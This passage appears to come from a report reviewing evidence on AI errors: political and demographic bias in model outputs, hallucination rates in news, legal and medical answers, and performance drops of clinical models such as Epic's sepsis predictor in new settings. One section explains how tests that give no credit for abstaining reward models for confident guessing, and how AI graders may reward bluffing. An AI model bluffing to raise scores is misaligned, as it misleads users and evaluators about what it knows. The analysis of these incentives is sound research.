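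In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, OpenAI (2025) looked for five kinds of political bias, including a model stating political opinions as its own and covering only one side. It reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. The 0.01% is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these figures are weak evidence about the models people use now.

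The deeper disagreement is over what "neutral" means. A model could match the average opinion of a country's voters, give both sides equal space, or follow the evidence. These aims conflict when one side is wrong about a fact. A model that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would do well on a test of equal treatment but mislead readers. Equal treatment works better for questions of value, such as how high taxes should be, but many political questions mix facts with values, and people disagree about which parts are factual.

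### From test prompts to deployed products

Most paired tests send a short prompt straight to a model, while a deployed product adds its own instructions, documents and filters. Two medical products show that these additions can change the result.

OpenEvidence, which tens of thousands of American doctors use daily, bases its answers on medical literature. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested it on 100 emergency cases with 20 patient labels, using the method of Omar and colleagues. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, so much of the bias found in language models used on their own did not appear. But it recommended mental health screening for 9% of patients with no stated identity, 22–24% of transgender patients, 47% of Black transgender women and 78–87% of homeless patients. One likely reason is that medical guidelines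 give firmer rules for treating a heart attack than for deciding when to screen for mental illness, which leaves more room for stereotypes to influence the model's advice.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race or gender in 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for consumers. The researchers warned that their data could not rule out differences large enough to matter to patients. The product also gave dangerously relaxed advice in about half of the emergencies.

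The size of the test helps explain that warning. Its 960 responses make at most 480 pairs. With 24,024 pairs, the margin of error for GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring gap was about 0.3 points. With 480 pairs and the same share of split decisions, it would be about 2.2 points, so the test could easily miss a bias as large as that model's. Finding no bias in a small test is therefore weak evidence that a product is fair.

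Products can also differ greatly on identical questions. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave OpenEvidence the same cases as ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence underestimated 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. This is a difference in safety, not bias, but it shows that a result for one health product is a poor guide to another.

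*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general-purpose language models with a specialized hiring product on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. It used the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so 1 means equal rates. The lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with the product and 0.809 with the best language model. The researchers were testing their own company's product, so an outsider should repeat the comparison. Their method includes real differences in schooling and experience, which a paired test removes, so they can't tell whether a lower ratio comes from the model or from those differences.

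An employer could run both checks on the tool it uses, by swapping names on a sample of its own applications and by comparing selection rates across groups. If swapping names changed the results, hiding them might help, as it did in the Japanese test, but the tool could still infer an applicant's group from schools, hobbies and word choice.

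## False statements by AI assistants

A factual question usually has a right answer, so researchers can check an AI assistant's reply directly instead of comparing its replies about different groups. An assistant may give a wrong date, cite a court case that never took place, or cite a real case for something the judge did not say. Published rates of these errors, known as hallucinations, range from under 10% of answers to almost 90%. Models differ, but much of that range comes from which questions researchers ask and what they count as an error.

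### Why models invent facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns whatever patterns help it predict text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can get birthdays wrong because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

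The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, proved that pretraining leads to such errors even when all the training text is true. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false, and the model "accepts" any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. For questions with many possible wrong answers, the two error rates are related roughly as follows:

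error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognizing

A model that could not tell which birthdays are true would get about half of the recognition test wrong, and nearly all the birthdays it wrote would be wrong. The rule assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration, so the training that makes it good at prediction also makes it produce some falsehoods.

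For facts with no pattern, the theory predicts that the share of false answers should be at least about as large as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the argument. The argument also explains why models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since that date appears many times in the training text.

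Other errors come from weaknesses in the model. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because language models process words in chunks rather than letter by letter. A later model from the same company, trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better reasoning can fix a counting error, but it can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. To avoid a false answer in that case, the model has to look up the date or indicate that it doesn't have it.

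Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it couldn't answer most of what people ask, so developers have to balance false answers against unanswered questions.

### Why tests reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it more helpful and accurate, and they judge their progress partly by its scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

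Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can reliably answer 70. On the other 30, the cautious model outputs "I don't know" and the guessing model guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Guessing model | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

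With no penalty, the guessing model wins despite 24 false statements. With the penalty, it loses badly.

If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points for answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a required confidence of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (Kalai and colleagues list it as 2, which does not fit their own formula). For 90%, it is 9. They want the standard tests to state the required confidence in the instructions, as some school exams do. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

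Their argument shows that guessing can raise test scores, but it doesn't measure how many of today's hallucinations this incentive causes. The remedy also depends on whether a model can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and some evidence suggests that models can. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had a Google model answer each question in a medical exam 41 times, and withheld the answer when too few of the attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from about 68% on all questions to 82.5% on those the model still answered, but it left 45% unanswered.

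### How experts mark answers

A hospital that wants to know how often a chatbot misleads patients can estimate the error rate in ordinary use by testing it on a random sample of patients' real messages. Testing it on difficult questions that doctors write to expose weaknesses shows where the chatbot fails, but not how often patients will see it fail.

The hospital then needs a rubric, a written guide to what counts as an error. Otherwise, one doctor may fail an answer for leaving out a rare side effect while another passes it. Good rubrics also grade severity, because a misspelled drug name and a tenfold overdose shouldn't count the same. The markers shouldn't know which system or person wrote each answer, although a chatbot's style sometimes gives it away.

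At least two people should mark some of the same answers, to show how much the result depends on the marker. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but it can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose two doctors mark 100 answers, each flags 10, and they agree on 90. Of the 15 answers flagged by at least one doctor, only 5 were flagged by both.

| | Second doctor flags | Second doctor passes |
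|---|---|---|
| First doctor flags | 5 | 5 |
| First doctor passes | 5 | 85 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high. But two doctors who each flagged 10% of the answers at random would both flag an answer 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds luck, as a share of the most by which it could:

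kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.44, the doctors agree only moderately because, as the table shows, they both flagged only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged half of all the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.8.

Expert marking is slow, so researchers increasingly use another language model instead. They give this AI grader the question, the rubric and usually a correct answer to compare with. Four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use AI graders. These graders may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right, which would reward bluffing even more.

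Researchers can check an AI grader by having experts mark a sample of the same answers. Suppose the experts find 50 false answers in a sample of 500. The grader catches 40 of them (80%) and wrongly flags 9 of the other 450 (2%). If it later flags 5% of a much larger set, the actual share of false answers, x, should satisfy 0.8x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.05, which gives about 3.8%. The correction works only if the new answers resemble the ones the experts checked, because a grader that does well on English news questions may do badly on French law.

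### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and were not designed to trick the assistants. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

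The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least one issue, significant or minor, in 81%. For the accuracy criterion, "significant" meant an error that could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
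| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% figure covers answers with any kind of significant issue, not just falsehoods. The most common problem was sourcing, which includes citing a page that doesn't support the claim and citing nothing. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, appeared in 20% of answers. Gemini also raised the average considerably. The other three assistants together had significant issues in about 34% of their answers.

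The rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A tester's choice of questions could therefore change the reported rate about fivefold, even with the same assistants on the same day.

Among answers that the BBC marked, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, but some of this improvement may come from easier questions. The EBU had to finalize its questions further in advance the second time, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants.

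The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because assistants use their journalism and compete for their audiences. Hiding the assistants' names prevented journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still have been too hard on all of them. Staff checked every significant issue the journalists reported, which would be more likely to remove unfair marks than to find missed errors. The account of the method gives no kappa or other agreement figure, so a reader can't tell whether the 271 journalists were consistent in separating minor issues from significant ones.

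The study also supports the argument about guessing, because assistants that answer almost every question will answer some they should have declined. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round.

### Legal research

Lawyers need to know whether a case exists, whether it is still good law and whether it supports their argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases only the simplest failure. Citing a real case can still mislead if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or a court has since overturned it, and this error is harder to notice because a search will find the case.

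*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, who asked early chatbots about American federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Legal publishers responded with tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database of legal documents and a model then writes an answer from the results.

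Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested whether access to a legal database stops AI tools from hallucinating. They wrote over 200 legal questions, registered them in advance so that they could not drop inconvenient ones without disclosing it, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

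Searching a database reduced false answers but did not eliminate them. A tool can also fail to give an accurate answer without hallucinating. Westlaw's tool answered 42% of the questions accurately, and about a quarter of its answers were neither accurate nor hallucinated. The researchers designed the questions to find weaknesses, so the hallucination rates are probably higher than a lawyer would see in routine work. GPT-4's rate was 58% in one study and 43% in the other, which shows how much the results depend on study design.

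The tools in the study date from May 2024, and their makers have changed them since. A newer paper, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tests eight systems that the researchers built themselves by combining two search methods with four models. The questions were about the EU's data protection law, in English, and a national civil code, in French. The researchers split each answer into claims and compared them with evidence. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%.

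The best system combined GPT-5 with a traditional keyword search. In its answers on data protection, only 1.5% of the claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, because the answers averaged about 18 claims each. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, about 24% of 18-claim answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985^18), which is close to the observed rate. The per-answer rate is more useful to a lawyer who has to check the whole answer before using it.

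The search method mattered about as much as the model. When the researchers replaced the keyword search with one that looks for similar meanings, GPT-5's rate of unsupported or contradicted claims on data protection rose from 20.1% to 36.2%. Most of the additional problems were claims that the evidence didn't support, not ones it contradicted. Counting only contradictions, the rate with the second search method was 5.3%. These stricter figures need caution because the strict rate on the French questions was often higher than the ordinary one, which can't happen if both rest on the same judgments about the same claims.

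The error rate also depends on the type of source a model mentions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an expert checked every law and court precedent that models mentioned in their essays and found errors in 14.8% of the mentions of laws and 66.9% of the mentions of precedents. This fits the theory that models do worst on facts that rarely appear in their training data, since many texts quote an important law but few discuss an ordinary judgment. Supplying the text of the relevant laws with the question reduced the errors.

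Lawyers still submit false citations. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* mentions hallucinations in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. However, counts of such cases can't show how often the tools fail.

### Medical answers

A widely quoted figure on medical answers seems to be a mistake. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 Safety Report that models in one study gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They cite a study by Singhal and colleagues, whose closest figure measures something else.

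Singhal and colleagues chose 140 health questions that members of the public might ask. One group of clinicians answered them, and so did two Google models, Flan-PaLM and a version adapted for medicine called Med-PaLM. Other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing their source.

| Share of answers that | Clinicians | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained inappropriate or incorrect content | 1.4% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
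| Left out important information | 11.1% | 47.6% | 15.3% |
| Could lead to harm | 5.7% | 29.7% | 5.9% |

The 19% appears to be Med-PaLM's 18.7% rate of answers with inappropriate or incorrect content. Its rate of potentially harmful answers was 5.9%, about the same as the clinicians'. Med-PaLM made more errors than Flan-PaLM but left out much less. The researchers suggest it had learned to write longer answers, which cover more but leave more room for mistakes.

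The study doesn't prove that Med-PaLM was as safe as a doctor either. With 140 answers, the margin of error on 5.9% is about four percentage points. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the researchers couldn't calculate agreement between raters (kappa), and they call the harm ratings subjective. They also worked for the company that built the models. Above all, the study came out in 2023, and its models are far behind today's, so neither 19% nor 5.9% describes a current assistant.

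Later models have done better in comparisons of this kind. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, raters scored written answers to short patient cases. For following medical guidelines, clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. Raters also judged the models' answers potentially less harmful. Part of the gap may come from the written format, because busy clinicians may not write down everything they would tell a patient or check in person.

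Results like these seem inconsistent with the 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health dangerously understated the urgency of about half of the emergencies. The tests probably measure different abilities. A model can write a thorough, well-informed answer about chest pain without telling the patient to go to hospital immediately. Even correct advice may not help someone who misunderstands it.

### Invented text in transcripts

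Even transcription software can invent text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's transcription system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to speak. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark.

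Transcripts contained invented text more often when the recordings had long pauses, which are typical of people with aphasia. The failure was therefore also a bias, because it disproportionately affected people who already had trouble making themselves understood. A 1% rate can matter a great deal in a hospital, where a doctor may later rely on the transcript without remembering the exact words.

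The study tested Whisper as it was in 2023, so its 1% figure is not an estimate for the transcription tools on sale now. The study is still good evidence that a fluent transcript can contain sentences with no basis in the recording. A clinic can check its own tool by comparing a sample of transcripts with the audio, if it has kept the recordings.

### What has improved and what persists

Although hallucination has become less common, Bengio and colleagues found that leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. They based this partly on results up to November 2025 from SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. This test mainly measures recall of facts from training. An assistant that searches the web can avoid many of those errors, though it can also find an unreliable page or misread what it finds.

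Current assistants seem to handle well-known falsehoods better than their reputation suggests. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so two AI products that answer the same question can differ in reliability.

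Assistants still have difficulty in other areas with questions that contain a false assumption. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on legal questions of this kind. Journalists have probably already corrected a famous piece of propaganda, so an assistant can find the correction online, but nobody is likely to have published a correction of one tenant's mistaken belief about a lease.

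For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive political questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current. They also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, which could lead someone in Scotland to follow an English rule.

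These errors are harder to spot than an invented court case, because the statement was once true or is true somewhere else. Some chatbots also changed their answers from one day to the next, which a tester or user who asks each question only once would miss.

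## Systems that perform worse in a new setting

A medical model that works well in the hospitals where it was developed may work badly in another hospital. Researchers call the cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient.

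### How settings differ

A system's inputs may change while the disease stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested software that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The developers had built it on photographs that experts took in hospitals, with fixed cameras and eye drops to widen the pupils. In the test, field workers went from house to house in India with handheld cameras and no drops. The software found 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it marked for referral needed one.

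The base rate may also change in a new setting. In the earlier fraud example, most flags were wrong because fraud was rare, and the same arithmetic applies when a hospital moves a detector to healthier patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, measured a Google system that found 97.0% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the other patients. The table applies those two rates to 10,000 patients in three places.

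| Share with severe disease | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 | 324 | 25% |
| 3.7% | 359 | 347 | 49% |
| 1% | 97 | 356 | 79% |

The middle row matches the Indian programme, where 49.3% of the flags for severe disease were false. From the top row to the bottom, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of correct flags falls by 90%. With equally accurate software, a clinic in the bottom row would see almost four false alarms for every severe case.

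Concept drift, a change in the relationship between an input and the outcome, is the hardest change to notice. For example, a model might treat an order for antibiotics as a sign of serious infection. An order is a strong sign where doctors prescribe antibiotics sparingly but a much weaker one where they prescribe them freely, even though nothing in the patient's record looks unusual. A hospital can discover the problem only by checking which patients turned out to be ill.

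### Testing a system at a new site

The standard check is external validation, which tests the system on patients from somewhere the developer did not use. The testers freeze the system so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. They include every eligible patient over a set period, because choosing patients could leave out the difficult ones. They then compare the system's scores with the ground truth.

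A good report covers discrimination, calibration and alert burden. Discrimination is how well the scores separate patients who fall ill from those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who falls ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match how often patients fall ill. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. A model that doubled everyone's risk would still rank patients in the same order, so the error would not change its AUC.

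Alert burden is the work that the system's alerts create for staff. If 13% of alerts are correct, staff must check about eight to find one real case. The AUC does not measure this burden because it does not depend on how common the illness is.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

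In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Distribution shift was only part of the reason, because Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when; the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

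Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model*, cite outside tests in which the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that random alerts in two county emergency departments would have ruled out sepsis about as well as the model did.

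Those results no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to Epic's 2022 revision, a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the revision, but more than 100 organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients.

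To compare sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

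A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

The table also shows that the base rate alone doesn't determine what share of flags are false. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, which by itself would make a larger share of MetroHealth's flags false. The share was smaller because MetroHealth's false positive rate was much lower. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital. MetroHealth had more such cases, while Michigan treated more complex patients. Error rates usually change with the patients, so a hospital has to measure them again as well as adjust for its own base rate.

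The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model would have given a usable warning in only about 42% of cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

The study's method of identifying sepsis was also imperfect. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert could therefore look correct because it had prompted those orders. A large effect is unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

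### One model, two accuracy figures

The revised model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so testers must decide what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues tested it on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a hospital network near Boston that had not tuned the model. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one, when they counted each hospitalization once by its highest score. It was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they counted predictions hour by hour and treated a prediction as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours.

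Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method, counting each hospitalization once, overstates the model's performance. Patients with sepsis typically stayed almost a week, while those without it stayed less than five hours, so they had less time to trigger a false alert. Counting hour by hour is closer to what a nurse sees, though the result depends on the time window the researchers choose.

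Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They attribute this to early false alarms, which can silence later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, but a hospital that plans to use muting should test the model with it switched on.

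### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's eye-screening system performed well in testing before Thai clinics tried it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested the software on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The software found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while human graders found 74%. But the test used only photographs clear enough to grade, so it could not show what would happen to patients with unclear photographs.

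Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

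The software still recognized diabetic retinopathy well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, with almost the same rate of false positives. The problems in the clinics came mainly from photographs that the software did not grade and from the rules for what to do next.

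The later Indian results come from Aravind Eye Hospitals, where Brant and colleagues took a random sample of photographs from 4,537 patients at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. American eye doctors graded the photographs. The system rated four severe cases as only moderate, but it also referred moderate cases to a doctor, so it missed none of the patients with severe disease. The sample included fewer than 150 such patients, so the true share missed could be as high as about 2%.

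The software had better results in India, but it still rejected 20.9% of the images there, about the same share as in Thailand, while the doctors judged only 13.1% ungradable. The better results therefore do not mean that it had learned to read poor photographs. It rejected 32.5% of the images from people over 60 and 14.9% of the rest, so older patients were more likely to need a further check.

The difference was partly in how the clinics handled bad photographs. Indian staff took up to three pictures of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none was clear enough. At some sites, an eye doctor also reviewed the cases remotely. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes a similar change Google made in Thailand, where specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

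The studies also measured different things. Beede and colleagues observed the whole process, including the queues and wasted journeys. Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google, calculated accuracy only from gradable photographs on which all three doctors reached agreement. Their figures are good evidence that the software still recognized the disease after years of use, but they don't measure how long patients waited or how many made a wasted journey.

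### AI medical devices after approval

Few AI medical devices get such a thorough check once they are on sale. Nearly all of those in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require a company to test the device on new patients first. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of problems in the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices.

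*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of company.

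A later study gives weaker support for that link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a slightly different list and counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, devices with missing information about studies had a recall risk about 1.4 times as high, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

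Many of these recalls may have nothing to do with a change of setting. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone, so hardware faults could explain some of the difference. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, a lower share than for other 510(k) devices.

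A low recall rate is only partly reassuring, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company can recall a product. Staff would notice a scanner that will not switch on, but they could easily overlook software that misses a few more tumours in one hospital than in another. The FDA's reports of harm and malfunction would probably not reveal that difference either. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 of these reports about AI devices and found that fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of them. The reports had the usual weaknesses of incident reports, and none recorded where the event happened, which an investigator would need to know to spot a device that fails in one kind of hospital.

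In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisers. The agency sought information on current practice, and the request did not itself require companies to monitor anything.

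### Drift and silent updates

Even when a system stays in the same hospital, its performance may drift as the hospital buys new cameras, treats different patients or changes its procedures. The system can also cause the change itself, if its alerts lead doctors to order more tests and those tests then feed into its scores.

A gradual decline in accuracy is hard to detect when the illness is rare. Google's monitoring programme sampled about 400 images a quarter. At the rates in the Indian study, those would include roughly 13 severe cases that doctors could grade. If the share the software recognized as severe fell from 97% to 85%, the expected number it failed to recognize would rise from 0.4 to about two a quarter, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Brant and colleagues' main results combine four and a half years of images, which makes the average more reliable but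 could hide a year of poor performance.

Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model may make it worse, and *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of recalls. The risk is greater when a supplier runs the model on its own computers and replaces it without telling customers. A hospital could then rely on a validation of a version it no longer uses.

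Hospitals can guard against this by asking suppliers to announce each new version and by running the same old cases through it to see whether the model's results have changed. This test can't detect changes in the patients, so hospitals also need to check a fresh sample from time to time.

### How far local testing and retraining help

The study of the revised Epic model does not show how much local tuning, or retraining on a hospital's own patients, improved it. The tuned model beat the original at all four sites, but Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed other faults in the original, and the study did not include an untuned version for comparison. The result therefore gives only limited support to the common argument that hospitals can fix most such failures by testing a system locally and retraining it. At Tufts, the untuned model's AUC of 0.86 per hospitalization was within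 the range of the tuned ones. Tuttle and colleagues still expect that tuning would have improved it. They cite a tuned version at a different hospital system that scored 0.84 per prediction, compared with their own 0.62.

Retraining has limits even where it works. After tuning, between 74% and 87% of the revised model's flags were still wrong at the thresholds in the table, because sepsis is uncommon and hard to predict. Wong and colleagues collected their data immediately after each hospital switched to the new model, so their results don't show how long the benefit of tuning lasts. Retraining also can't fix problems outside the model, such as the slow internet in a Thai clinic.

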